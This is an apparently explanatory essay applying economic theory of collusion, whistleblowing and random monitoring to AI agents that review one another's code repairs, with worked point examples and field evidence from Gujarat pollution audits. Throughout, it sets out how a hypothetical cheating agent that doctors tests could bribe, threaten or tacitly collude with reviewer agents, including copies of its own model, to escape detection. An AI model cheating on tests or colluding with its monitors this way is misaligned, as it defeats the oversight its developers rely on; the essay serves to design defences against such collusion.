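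An outsider that the pair does not control can also restore deterrence, because it can expose cheating even when the reviewer stays silent. If it does so with probability p, the pair expects to gain 10 − 40p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/4. With a fine of 100 points, a probability above 1/10 would be enough.

An outsider that makes mistakes has to check more cases. Suppose it is as accurate as the reviewer in the running example, and the company acts on its reports. Honest subjects are sometimes fined too, so the deterrent depends on how much more often cheaters get a "bad" signal than honest subjects do, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the outsider checks a share s of all cases, cheating raises the expected fine by 40 × 0.7 × s = 28s, so s has to be above about 36% to deter cheating. At that rate, an honest subject loses an average of 1.4 points per case to mistaken fines.

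The pair can also try to bribe the outsider. If all three agents trade freely, the argument about the pair applies equally to the larger group. The principal can make the outsider harder to reach by choosing it at random, but the designer of any scheme with a third party has to explain why that party stays out of the coalition.

### The outsider who profits from failure

The idea of sending money out of the group comes from research on teams. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied workers who produce something together and are tempted to leave the effort to each other. They can observe the total output but not one another's effort, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the article.

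Suppose each of two agents can make an effort that costs it 6 points and adds 10 to the team's output. Both should work, but if they split the output equally, each gains only 5 points from its own effort, so neither works. No other way of dividing the output would keep both working, because each would have to lose at least 6 points whenever output fell from 20 to 10. Their combined loss would have to be at least 12 points, but output falls by only 10.

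Holmstrom solves this by no longer requiring that the agents' payments add up to what they produced. The two agents divide the output if it reaches 20. Otherwise, an outsider, whom economists call a *budget breaker*, takes all of it. An agent that shirks then loses 10 points to save 6. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships, which distribute all their output among their members.

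The contract has two weaknesses even when the outsider is honest. First, an agent that expects its partner to shirk will shirk too, since its own effort would be wasted. Second, breaking the budget does not always produce the right effort when agents dislike risk, as *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows. Such agents can sometimes do without an outsider under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

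A more damaging criticism is that the outsider can profit by bribing an agent to shirk. Baliga and Sjöström's *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009) traces this criticism to a 1984 article by Eswaran and Kotwal. The outsider receives nothing when the team succeeds and 10 points when one agent shirks. If it offers an agent 5 points to shirk, that agent earns 5 instead of the 4 it would have made by working, the outsider keeps the other 5, and the agent that worked loses 6. Holmstrom's contract works only if such side deals are impossible.

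Fines for cheating have the same weakness. If the fines go to an outside agent, that agent can bribe the reviewer to accuse an honest subject, and together they gain 40 points. Sending the fines to a fund that no agent controls avoids this. In training, the company does not need a fund, because it can deduct points without giving them to anyone.

### Supervisors who side with the people they watch

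*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) focuses on the person who reports to the employer. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The employer sees only that the parts arrive. If nobody can make hidden payments, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage and reduce the worker's pay when the engineer finds many faults. The engineer's report then affects only the worker's income, so the engineer has no reason to lie.

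Hidden payments between the worker and the engineer undo this arrangement. The two choose whichever report brings them the most money together, then divide the gain. Since the engineer can always understate the number of faults, the employer learns nothing from the report. Tirole concludes that the employer would not hire an engineer in this case, although an honest one would have been worth the wage.

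His conclusion is less bleak if the employer can observe something else related to quality, such as the number of parts that customers return. Tying the engineer's pay to that figure gives the engineer a reason to press the worker for better parts. A coalition also does no harm if the result is measured in money and the supervisor does not mind risk. The supervisor can then guarantee the employer a fixed income and keep the rest, so any misconduct it overlooks reduces what it keeps.

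Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Parisian accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly as evidence that supervisors side with the people they watch. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops because they usually sided with their employees. Tirole also suggests that long relationships help coalitions hold together, which may be one reason organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A company running AI agents could do something similar by giving each subject a new reviewer for every task and keeping no memory of earlier partners.

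### Colluders who hide things from each other

In Tirole's example, the worker and the engineer easily agree on a plan. Later researchers studied what happens when colluders have private information and must bargain without trusting each other. Che and Kim (2006) write in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that the main insight of Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's research is that this private information makes collusion costly.

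In the running example, a subject that has doctored the tests does not know whether the reviewer noticed, which happens with probability 0.8. If the subject offers a bribe after the review, a reviewer that noticed nothing will take it too. The subject expects to lose only 0.8 × 40 = 32 points if it pays nothing, so it will not offer more than 32. The company therefore needs a reward of just over 32 rather than 40, though this is still too high to prevent staged offences. A less observant reviewer can be harder to corrupt. If the reviewer noticed only 70% of cheating, the most the subject would offer would drop to 28, and a reward of 29 would prevent both bribery and staged offences.

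The pair can get round this by making a deal before the review, in which the subject pays the reviewer not to look. With a 70% chance of noticing and a reward of 29, the reviewer gives up about 20 points on average and the subject saves 28, so a bribe of 24 leaves both better off. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add such bribes to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore them when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. A principal can make these deals less attractive by requiring evidence that the reviewer opened the file.

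Che and Kim use the colluders' secrets in a more general way, which they call "selling the firm to the coalition". In their example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Suppose each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90 and only that supplier knows it. The buyer could hold an auction in which the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid. Each supplier then bids its true cost, and the buyer pays 60 on average. But if the suppliers collude, one bids 90, so the buyer pays 90.

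Under the alternative, the buyer always pays 60 to the *losing* bidder, who must then pay the winner the amount the winner bid. A supplier with cost c does best to bid 45 + c/3. If the costs are 30 and 60, the bids are 55 and 65, so the cheaper supplier does the job for 55 and makes a profit of 25, while the other keeps the remaining 5. The two have nothing to gain by rigging the bids, because the buyer pays 60 regardless and the cheaper supplier already does the job.

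This works only if the suppliers begin colluding after they agree to take part. Otherwise they can refuse the job whenever both their costs are above 60. Che and Kim also assume that suppliers do not mind risk, can cover a loss, and know how likely each cost is. When only some of the agents collude, the principal also has to protect the other agents, because the coalition may gain at their expense.

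When agents' private information is correlated, Che and Kim's method generally works with three or more agents but fails with two. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, had found that with two such agents, the best collusion-proof contract does not reach the efficient result that the principal could get if the agents did not collude. This applies to two reviewers of the same repair, since both signals depend on whether the subject cheated.

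Selling the firm also works poorly when misconduct is hidden. It protects the buyer because the buyer knows what it pays and that the job gets done. But if an agent doctors a company's tests, the company bears a loss it may not discover for months. To pass that loss on to the pair, the company would have to measure the damage, and if it could do that reliably, it would need a reviewer less.

### Fines for disagreement

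If the subject and the reviewer both know what happened, the company can question them separately and compare their answers. For example, the subject could lose 15 points if both say it cheated, and nobody would lose any points if both say it was honest. If their answers differ, each would have to give 40 points to a third party.

A subject that has cheated and expects the reviewer to tell the truth loses 15 points by confessing and 40 by denying it. If the subject confesses, the reviewer loses nothing by confirming the confession and 40 by contradicting it. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, and it makes cheating unprofitable, because the subject gains 10 points by cheating and loses 15. But there is another equilibrium, in which both always say "honest". Their answers match, so neither is fined, and the subject keeps its 10 points.

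Implementation theory, which Eric Maskin helped found, studies when a principal can design rules that leave only the desired equilibria. John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed rules that work in stages. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 100 or 20 to the buyer, but a court does not. The buyer states the value, and the seller may challenge it. A challenged buyer pays a fine and then receives an offer to buy the good for 60. If the buyer lied about a good worth 100, it will accept, and the seller earns a reward. If the good is worth 20, the buyer will refuse, and the seller pays a fine for the false challenge. The seller therefore challenges only lies, and the buyer has no reason to lie.

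The offer works because a buyer who values the good at 100 wants something that a buyer who values it at 20 does not. A subject that doctored the tests and one that did honest work both want more points, so they would make the same choice between sums of money. The company could tell them apart by offering an inspection. If a challenged subject could earn 5 points by passing and lose 100 by failing, an honest subject would accept and a cheat would refuse. The company would then need a way to find the truth, but would have to use it only after a challenge.

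People do not always play such games as the theory predicts. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory. It failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when buyers and sellers both knew what the good was worth. Many of the lies seem to have come from participants who doubted that their partners would act rationally, which is a problem for any scheme in which agents must rely on each other's reasoning.

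Fines for disagreement also depend heavily on shared knowledge. When cheating is rare, as in the second version of the running example, a reviewer that sees "bad" and expects the subject to answer truthfully has a better chance of avoiding the fine if it reports "good". The fine therefore discourages the reviewer from reporting what it saw, as an oversized deposit does.

In *Fighting Collusion*, Āzacis and Vida (2021) apply the theory to competition policy. They consider an authority that wants firms to produce amounts that depend on costs only the firms know, and ask which goals it can achieve without the firms being able to collude on their reports. Firms' reports may match because the firms agreed on them beforehand.

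### Keeping the third party out of the coalition

Suppose an architect and a builder both know what each contributed to a building, but no outsider can tell. In Baliga and Sjöström's scheme, they report separately to a judge and pay fines to a third party if their reports differ. Without the third party, the judge could punish both only by destroying something valuable, such as the building, and the two would agree to call off the punishment before it happened. Fines avoid this problem because they destroy nothing and the third party would not want to give them up.

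But the third party can conspire with the builder. If the fines are 40 points each, the builder deliberately contradicts the architect, and the third party collects 80 points and returns 60 to the builder. The builder and the third party each gain 20 points, and the architect loses 40. Earlier economists had dismissed third-party contracts for this reason, arguing that such contracts required an incorruptible outsider.

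Baliga and Sjöström reply that the conspirators have to enforce their own deal. The judge, which could be a computer program, takes reports and moves money in secret. Once the third party has its 80 points, it can deny that the builder contradicted the architect. The builder can complain to whoever supervises the side deal, but it cannot prove what it told the judge. Questioning them both does not reveal who is lying, because the builder wants the 60 points and the third party wants to keep them, whatever happened. A builder that expects the third party to break its promise does better to tell the truth.

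The argument assumes that colluders have no more power to enforce a deal than the principal has. It also assumes that the judge's visible decision does not reveal the reports, which is why Baliga and Sjöström have the judge order the same thing every time and leave the parties to renegotiate it. Even then, they first prove only that an honest equilibrium exists. To rule out other equilibria, they add an opening round that would be awkward to use outside a proof. The two main parties each name a whole number, and the one that names the higher number can secure the payoff it would have had under honesty.

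Secrecy alone is not enough to make Holmstrom's team contract work, because the team's output is public. The outsider can promise an agent 5 points if output falls to 10, and anyone can verify that it fell. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an outsider is of no use if the contract does not ask for reports. They make the outsider useful again by paying it to report an agent it has bribed. When output is low, the outsider may secretly name an agent, who then pays 40 points, half to the outsider and half to the other agent. An outsider that has bribed an agent to shirk earns another 20 points by naming it. The agent foresees this and refuses the bribe.

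These schemes work only if the fines outweigh any gain from lying and the agents can pay them. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) examines agents that cannot lose more than they have. Such agents may be unable to make the side payments that would maximize their joint payoff, so the principal has to consider how it divides rewards among them as well as the total. Limited funds can help the principal if the fine is something the subject could not have offered as a bribe. A subject that stands to lose 40 points of training reward but has only 15 points' worth of computing time to give away can offer at most 15 for silence, so a reward of 16 for reporting is enough.

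Keeping reports secret may be harder with AI agents than with an architect and a builder. An agent could show its partner a log of the messages it sent, and a partner that runs on the same model might predict them. Agents that expect to work together again can also punish a broken promise without proof. A principal can at least accept reports through a channel that leaves no record the agent can share, and pay for many cases at once so that the balance does not reveal any single report. In "Breaking the Secret", by contrast, the confiscation of deposits is public, so colluders can base a side deal on it.

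## Choosing the reporter at random

If the principal chooses the reporter at random, the subject does not know in advance whom to bribe. Suppose the software company has ten agents that could review a repair. It can draw one of them after the repair is finished, so that the repairing agent does not know while working which reviewer it will face. It can also ask all ten for a report and then draw the one that counts. In both cases it can keep the result of the draw from the subject, or even from the reviewers. If the same agents work together for a long time, it can draw new pairs for every task.

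### Paying a reporter that may not count

As before, the subject gains 10 points by cheating and loses 40 if the company confirms an accusation, and reviewers always notice cheating. The company awards 29 points for a confirmed accusation, just below the 30 at which staged offences become profitable. If all ten agents review the repair and only one report counts, each expects to earn 2.9 points by accusing, so a favour worth 3 points is enough to keep a reviewer silent.

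The company can restore the incentive by dividing the intended reward, r, by the probability of being drawn, p, and awarding r/p to a reviewer who is drawn. A reviewer with a one in ten chance of earning 290 points expects 29, the same as a reviewer who is certain to earn 29. Any deposit has to be divided by p too, or a false accusation that was unprofitable will become profitable.

If all ten reviewers accuse a cheat, choosing one reporter at random means the engineer has to investigate one accusation instead of ten. The company saves nothing on rewards, because one scaled payment of 290 costs as much as ten payments of 29.

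Rare, large payments also have drawbacks. An agent that reviews 20 repairs has a 12% chance of never being drawn, so it may learn little about what honest reporting earns. It may also be unable to afford a deposit ten times as large. A reward of 290 also exceeds the limit of 30, so the subject and the reviewers could stage an offence and share 260 points.

### Why a draw does not make bribes dearer by itself

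If the company names a single reviewer and pays it 29 points for a confirmed accusation, the subject has to pay at least 29 points for the reviewer's silence. If the company instead draws one of ten reviewers at random after the act, the subject can buy a promise of silence from all ten beforehand. Each reviewer gives up a one-in-ten chance of earning 29 points, so it will sell its promise for 2.9. The ten promises together cost 29 points, the same as the silence of one known reviewer. Raising the reward to 290 points raises both totals to 290.

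This result holds for any number of reviewers, as long as they keep their promises and care only about average payoffs. If they dislike risk, a draw makes bribery cheaper, because each will accept a guaranteed payment of less than 2.9 instead of a small chance of 29. A draw also doesn't deter a subject and ten reviewers that trade freely, for the same reason that no payment rule deters one subject and one reviewer that trade freely.

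### What the subject has to risk

The calculation changes if reviewers can break their promises. A reviewer that sold its silence for 2.9 points and then learns that the company has drawn it can still earn 29 by accusing the subject. To prevent this, the subject has to offer the drawn reviewer 29 points. But if the draw is secret, any of the ten reviewers can claim to have been drawn. The subject can then be sure of silence only by paying each of them 29 points, or 290 in total, to avoid a fine of 40. The company still pays no more than 29.

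This protection disappears if the chosen reviewer can prove that the company picked it, for example by forwarding the company's message. The company can avoid this by collecting all ten reports before the draw, so that the subject has no chosen reviewer to find. But then no reviewer knows it was chosen when it reports, so none is tempted to break its promise, and the subject can again buy all ten for 29 points. A secret draw therefore works best when the chosen reviewer knows it was chosen but cannot prove it.

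Bribing many agents also exposes the subject to those that refuse. Suppose 20% of the reviewers in a large pool will not take any bribe. If the company draws a single reviewer and the subject knows which, the subject has a 20% chance of meeting an honest one. Its expected fine is 8 points, so cheating is still worthwhile before it pays for any bribes. If the company draws three reviewers independently and any of them can expose the subject, the chance that at least one is honest is

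1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.

The expected fine rises to about 20 points, twice what the subject gains by cheating. With ten reviewers, the chance is 0.89.

A secret draw can achieve nearly as much with a single paid reviewer. Suppose that any of ten reviewers can report an attempted bribe, and that the company fines the subject for the attempt. If the subject approaches m of them, it escapes only if all m accept and the drawn reviewer is among them. The probability of this is

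(m/10) × 0.8^m.

The subject does best by approaching four or five reviewers, and even then it escapes only 16% of the time. If it knew which reviewer the company had drawn, it would escape 80% of the time.

Listening to more reviewers leads to more mistaken accusations. In the running example, a reviewer gets a "bad" signal from honest work with probability 0.1. With three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one accuses an honest subject is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The company therefore cannot fine a subject based on a single reviewer's accusation, and it has to check more accusations as it adds reviewers.

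Random choice offers some protection against fabricated reports, because a reviewer cannot choose to report on its rival. If one agent in a pool of ten holds a grudge against the subject, the company has only a one-in-ten chance of drawing that agent, whereas the agent could volunteer every time if the company asked for volunteers.

### When the reviewers are copies of one model

The figure of 0.49 assumes that the subject learns nothing about one reviewer's honesty from another's. Copies of one model with the same instructions may all have the same disposition. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the model refuses bribes, the chance of finding an honest reviewer stays at 0.2, whether it draws one copy or a hundred. Thirty reviewers built on three unrelated models provide at most as much protection as three reviewers.

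Copies are less of a problem if their refusals vary. Language models often respond differently to the same request. If a model refuses a given bribe in 20% of conversations, and the refusals are independent, the chance that at least one of three copies refuses is again 0.49. The company would have to test whether its reviewers' refusals are independent. Even then, a subject might find wording that persuades every copy.

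A subject that runs on the same model as its reviewers may also be able to predict whether they would take the bribe by considering whether it would do so itself. If this prediction is reliable, the subject will cheat only when the reviewers are corruptible, so even the original 20% chance of meeting an honest one will not deter it.

Idowu and colleagues warn of a related problem, tacit collusion, in which agents fine-tuned from the same foundation model are more likely to settle on the same course of action without communicating. They recommend using models with different architectures, training procedures and providers, and cite a study by Keppo and others in which larger groups and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. That finding supports variety in general, but it does not show how much more often a mixed pool of reviewers would refuse a bribe.

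### Changing partners

Agents can collude without bribes if they expect to meet again. Suppose two agents review each other's work in every round. Each gains 10 points by cheating and gives up a reward of 6 by keeping silent about the other, so silence earns each 4 points per round. An agent that accuses its partner gains 6 points at once but loses the 4 points it would have made in every later round with that partner. Keeping silent is therefore worthwhile if the two expect to work together for at least 1.5 more rounds.

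If the company draws new pairs from a group of 20 agents in each round, an agent meets any given partner in only one round out of 19, so a betrayed partner has to wait much longer to retaliate. Silence is then worthwhile only if the agents expect at least 1.5 × 19, or about 29, more rounds.

An AI agent might complete 29 more assignments in an hour, while a person might take years. Rotation therefore needs a very large group, or a way to stop agents from recognizing one another. Idowu and colleagues suggest measures including pseudonyms that change over time, a steady supply of new agents, and periodic changes of model version. They have not tested these measures, and they warn that agents may learn to track who has defected.

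If agents share such information, an agent's next partner can punish it for betraying the previous one, and the number of rounds needed falls back towards 1.5. Copies of one model might not need to share information. A copy that treats a favour to one copy as a favour to all will not report a partner it has never met.

### Pay that only the reviewer knows

Instead of concealing which reviewer it has drawn, the company can conceal how much that reviewer stands to lose by lying. Laffont and Martimort showed that private information makes it harder for colluders to reach a deal. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, ask whether a principal can create such information by randomizing pay. In the running example, their scheme works as follows:

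1. The company announces the odds of each possible wage, draws one, and tells only the reviewer what it is.
2. The subject decides whether to cheat.
3. If it cheated, it can offer the reviewer a bribe for a clean report.
4. The reviewer reports. If it lies, the company discovers the lie with a known probability, say one half, and the reviewer forfeits its wage.

A reviewer with a wage of w therefore loses w/2 on average by lying, and it accepts any larger bribe. With a fixed wage of 20 points, the subject has to offer more than 10. It gains only 10 by cheating, so this wage is enough to deter it. Because the company pays the wage whatever the reviewer reports, the reviewer has no reason to stage or invent an offence.

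The company can do the same for much less by paying a wage of 20 to one reviewer in four and nothing to the rest. If the subject offers almost nothing, three reviewers in four accept, but the fourth accuses it. Its average payoff is

10 − 0.25 × 40 = 0.

If the subject offers a little over 10 points, every reviewer accepts, but the bribe uses up the gain. The subject cannot profit either way, and the average wage is 5 points instead of 20.

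Ortner and Chassang show that the cheapest scheme uses a whole range of wages. In the example, the probability that the wage is at most w should be

30 / (40 − w/2), for w between 0 and 20.

Three quarters of reviewers still receive nothing, and the rest receive different amounts up to 20 points. A bribe of b points, up to 10, then succeeds with probability 30/(40 − b). A successful bribe saves the subject 40 − b points, so the subject recovers 30 points on average whatever it offers. That offsets the 30 points it loses by cheating and being caught. The average wage falls to about 2.7 points.

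| Scheme | Wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 for every reviewer | 20 |
| Two levels | 20 for one reviewer in four, 0 for the others | 5 |
| Cheapest | 0 for three in four, various amounts up to 20 for the others | 2.7 |

These savings depend entirely on keeping the reviewer's wage secret from the subject. If the subject could see the wage under the two-level scheme, it would offer a bribe of almost nothing three times out of four and about 10 points the fourth time, keeping an average of 7.5 of the 10 points it gained by cheating. Ortner and Chassang therefore consider it critical that monitors cannot prove their pay to the people they watch. The principal must also be able to commit to the random draw, since it would save money by secretly paying every reviewer nothing.

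Ortner and Chassang cite Operation Ampscam in New York City as a real example of mixing hard-to-corrupt monitors with ordinary ones. Police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes to approve poor work. Contractors could not tell the officers from ordinary inspectors, so offering a small bribe meant risking arrest.

Random pay can backfire if reviewers already differ in ways the subject cannot see, such as how much they dislike lying. Ortner and Chassang find that random wages deter more cheating than a fixed wage with the same average if slight reluctance to lie is common and strong reluctance is rare. If stronger reluctance is more common, the fixed wage does better, because cutting one reviewer's wage makes that reviewer much easier to bribe, while raising another's by the same amount makes less difference.

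A company that doesn't know which situation it is in can't find out from the total number of accusations, because if accusations fall after a change in pay, subjects could be cheating less or bribing more. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing reviewers on different wages under the existing scheme. Suppose most reviewers earn 10 points, but a few earn 0 or 20. Those on 0 accuse 2% of their subjects, those on 10 accuse 4%, and those on 20 accuse 9%. Since the company assigns subjects without regard to wages, all three groups face the same amount of cheating.

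Replacing some of the reviewers on 10 points with equal numbers on 0 and 20 would leave the average wage unchanged. If subjects did not change their behaviour, the new reviewers would accuse 5.5% of them rather than 4%, so in Ortner and Chassang's model, replacing a small number of reviewers this way will reduce cheating. The company learns this without checking any accusations, although the result assumes that a reviewer responds only to its own incentives.

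### A bribe the subject should not want to pay

The random wage affects only the reviewer. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) obtains a stronger result by making both colluders' payments depend on a secret draw. In its model, a supervisor has a signal about an agent's private information. According to Pollrich's summary for a research seminar, the principal first draws the payments at random and tells only the supervisor the result. The supervisor and the agent then report what they know.

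*Sweet Lemons* compares the failure of side deals under this scheme to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Only the seller knows whether a car is any good, so an eager seller makes the buyer suspicious. The two may then fail to agree even when both would benefit from a sale.

In a simplified version with the repairing agent and its reviewer, suppose the company draws a number x between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and tells only the reviewer. If the reviewer makes a confirmed accusation, it earns x points and the repairing agent loses 1.5x. Silence always saves the repairing agent more than the reviewer gives up, so the two have something to gain from every cover-up.

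But if the subject offers 40 points for silence, the reviewer accepts only if x is below 40. In those cases x averages 20, so the subject pays 40 points to save an average of 30. The reviewer accepts a larger offer at higher values of x too, but the subject still loses on average, because for any bribe b up to 100 it pays b and saves an average of 0.75b. The subject therefore does better to offer nothing, and the reviewer reports the cheating.

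von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that a principal can achieve anything under collusion that it could achieve if the supervisor's signal were public. That would make the engineer in Tirole's example worth hiring again. The theorem concerns what the principal can achieve in an equilibrium among agents that reason correctly about each other's incentives. A subject that misjudges what a bribe is worth might still pay one.

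Secret pay also helps when the subject and reviewer are copies of one model. The subject may know exactly how the reviewer thinks, but it does not know what number the company drew, and identical reviewers can have different prices if their numbers differ. However, the reviewer has to know the number. If the company trains the reviewer without revealing each draw, the reviewer cannot adjust its price, and the subject faces only the average.

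### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on random assignment comes from an experiment with human auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year study, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could therefore expect more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors were evidently skipping some required measurements.

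The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

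Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

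The reforms reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The worst polluters accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

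More inspections alone did not have the same effect. A related report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, gives preliminary results from a separate part of the experiment that doubled government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the audit reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a side payment. Without random assignment, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency. If the fee does not cover the cost of an audit, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip the measurements.

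When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have contributed.

The experiment also did not test a secret draw, because every plant knew its auditor and could have offered a bribe. Its main lesson for AI agents is that neither a subject nor its developer should choose or pay the reviewer. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results might weaken over time if the engineers who repeat the readings begin colluding with the auditors. They also suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The same trade-off applies to reviewing a large software project, since frequent rotation prevents a reviewer from forming a partnership with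 the subject but also from learning the code.

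## Acting on accusations that cannot be checked

The engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's smoke again. A company that oversees AI agents may have only the reviewer's word, and in that case it cannot reserve rewards for confirmed accusations. It can still choose how often to act on an accusation and how often to act without one, and these choices affect whether the reviewer lies or stays silent.

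### When the response gives the reporter away

The earlier sections mostly dealt with subjects that buy silence. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies subjects that threaten the reporter instead, in cases such as a police patrol, where only one officer sees what the other does. Anonymity helps little there, even with a cryptographic signature, because only one person could have made the report.

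Their model, applied to the repairing agent and its reviewer, has four steps:

1. The company announces how often it will intervene after an accusation and how often after a clean report.
2. The subject decides whether to cheat, and can threaten to harm the reviewer if the company intervenes.
3. The reviewer, which knows whether the subject cheated, accuses it or clears it.
4. The company intervenes at the announced rates. The subject sees whether it intervened but not what the reviewer reported, and carries out any threat that applies.

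Suppose the company intervenes by giving the repair to another agent. A subject that cheated then loses 40 points, while an honest subject loses nothing. The reviewer has to build on the repaired code, so it gains 20 points when the subject cheated and loses a little when the intervention disrupts honest work. The subject gains 10 points by cheating and loses 3 points for each point of harm it does to the reviewer.

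If the company intervenes after every accusation and at no other time, the subject can cheat and threaten to harm the reviewer by slightly more than 20 points if it makes an accusation. The reviewer would then lose more than it gained by accusing the subject, so it clears the subject instead. The company does not intervene, and the subject keeps its 10 points without having to carry out its threat.

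If the company also intervenes after 10% of clean reports, the threat makes the subject lose points. The subject cannot tell these interventions from the ones an accusation would cause, so it has to retaliate even when the reviewer kept quiet. Each time, it loses 40 points from the intervention and about 60 from retaliating, an average of 10 points per case, which cancels its gain from cheating.

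| Interventions after an accusation | Interventions after a clean report | Cheat's expected loss if the reviewer accuses it | Cheat's expected loss if it silences the reviewer | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 5% | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| 100% | 10% | 40 | 10 | No |
| 25% | 10% | 10 | 10 | No |

The subject chooses the smaller of the two losses, so the company must make both at least 10. If the subject could retaliate without any loss, the company would have to intervene after 25% of clean reports. That rate would deter cheating without any reviewer, so reports are useful here only because retaliating causes the subject a loss.

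Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the best policy may also involve ignoring some accusations. In their numerical example, the reviewer gains more from an intervention it asked for than from one it didn't. The closer the intervention rates after accusations and clean reports are, the less a reviewer can protect itself by keeping quiet, and the larger the threat needed to silence it. Under their formulas, the best policy is to intervene after 50% of accusations and about 5.2% of clean reports. The benefit is small, because a company that intervened after every accusation would need to intervene after only about 5.4% of clean reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that a government might prefer to act on every accusation to avoid suspicion that it is protecting the corrupt.

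A muted response also limits the damage from fabricated accusations. Under the last policy in the table, a reviewer that falsely accuses a rival raises the chance of an intervention from 10% to 25%, rather than from 0% to 100%. However, the interventions that protect honest reporters also protect malicious ones, and they may hurt honest subjects. If each intervention took 20 points from an honest subject, honesty would become less attractive, and the company would have to raise its intervention rates to about 31% after accusations and 12.5% after clean reports.

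The company must also keep its promise to intervene after clean reports, although it will be tempted to save money by not doing so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when the report is recorded. The reviewer privately chooses one of two lotteries, an accusation that raises an alarm 25% of the time or a clean report that raises one 10% of the time, and the company acts on every alarm. Nobody can tell from an alarm which lottery the reviewer chose, but the company can still work out what share of all reports are accusations. If 13% of cases produce an alarm, that share is (13 − 10) / (25 − 10), or 20%.

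A change in British accounting oversight suggests how this might work in practice. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only in response to complaints, so an investigated firm could guess that its auditor had complained. The panel then began investigating roughly 180 to 270 firms a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, because European accounting standards were changing over the same period.

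### What the number of complaints reveals

As with bribes, few accusations may mean that few subjects cheat or that many have silenced their reviewers. Malicious reviewers may also have invented some or all of the accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single policy, any complaint rate is compatible with any amount of misconduct.

A company can learn more by comparing policies if it keeps the ratio between the two intervention rates the same. Suppose it randomly assigns subjects to two groups. In one, it intervenes after 10% of accusations and 5% of clean reports. In the other, it doubles both rates, to 20% and 10%. This doubles a cheating subject's expected loss whether it silences its reviewer or lets the reviewer accuse it, so its choice between the two does not change. A subject that cheats under both policies therefore gets the same report under both. Any difference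 in complaints must come from subjects that cheat under the weaker policy but behave honestly under the stronger one.

If reviewers accuse 12% of subjects in the first group and 5% in the second, the stronger policy has stopped at least 7% of subjects from cheating. Apart from sampling error, this holds even if some reviewers are malicious and the company does not know what anyone stands to gain. But the company cannot tell from this comparison how many subjects in the second group still cheat.

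More surprisingly, a rise in complaints would also mean that cheating had fallen. A subject that cheats has a reason to threaten its reviewer into silence. If it stops cheating, it may also stop making threats, which leaves a malicious reviewer free to accuse it falsely.

The comparison can mislead if the ratio changes. Suppose subjects differ in how much they gain by cheating, and the company intervenes after 20% of accusations and 10% of clean reports. With the other payoffs as before, subjects that would gain more than 8 points cheat, and their reviewers report them. If the company now acts on every accusation, subjects that would gain between 8 and 10 points stop cheating. Those that would gain more still cheat but now silence their reviewers, so accusations fall to zero while some cheating continues.

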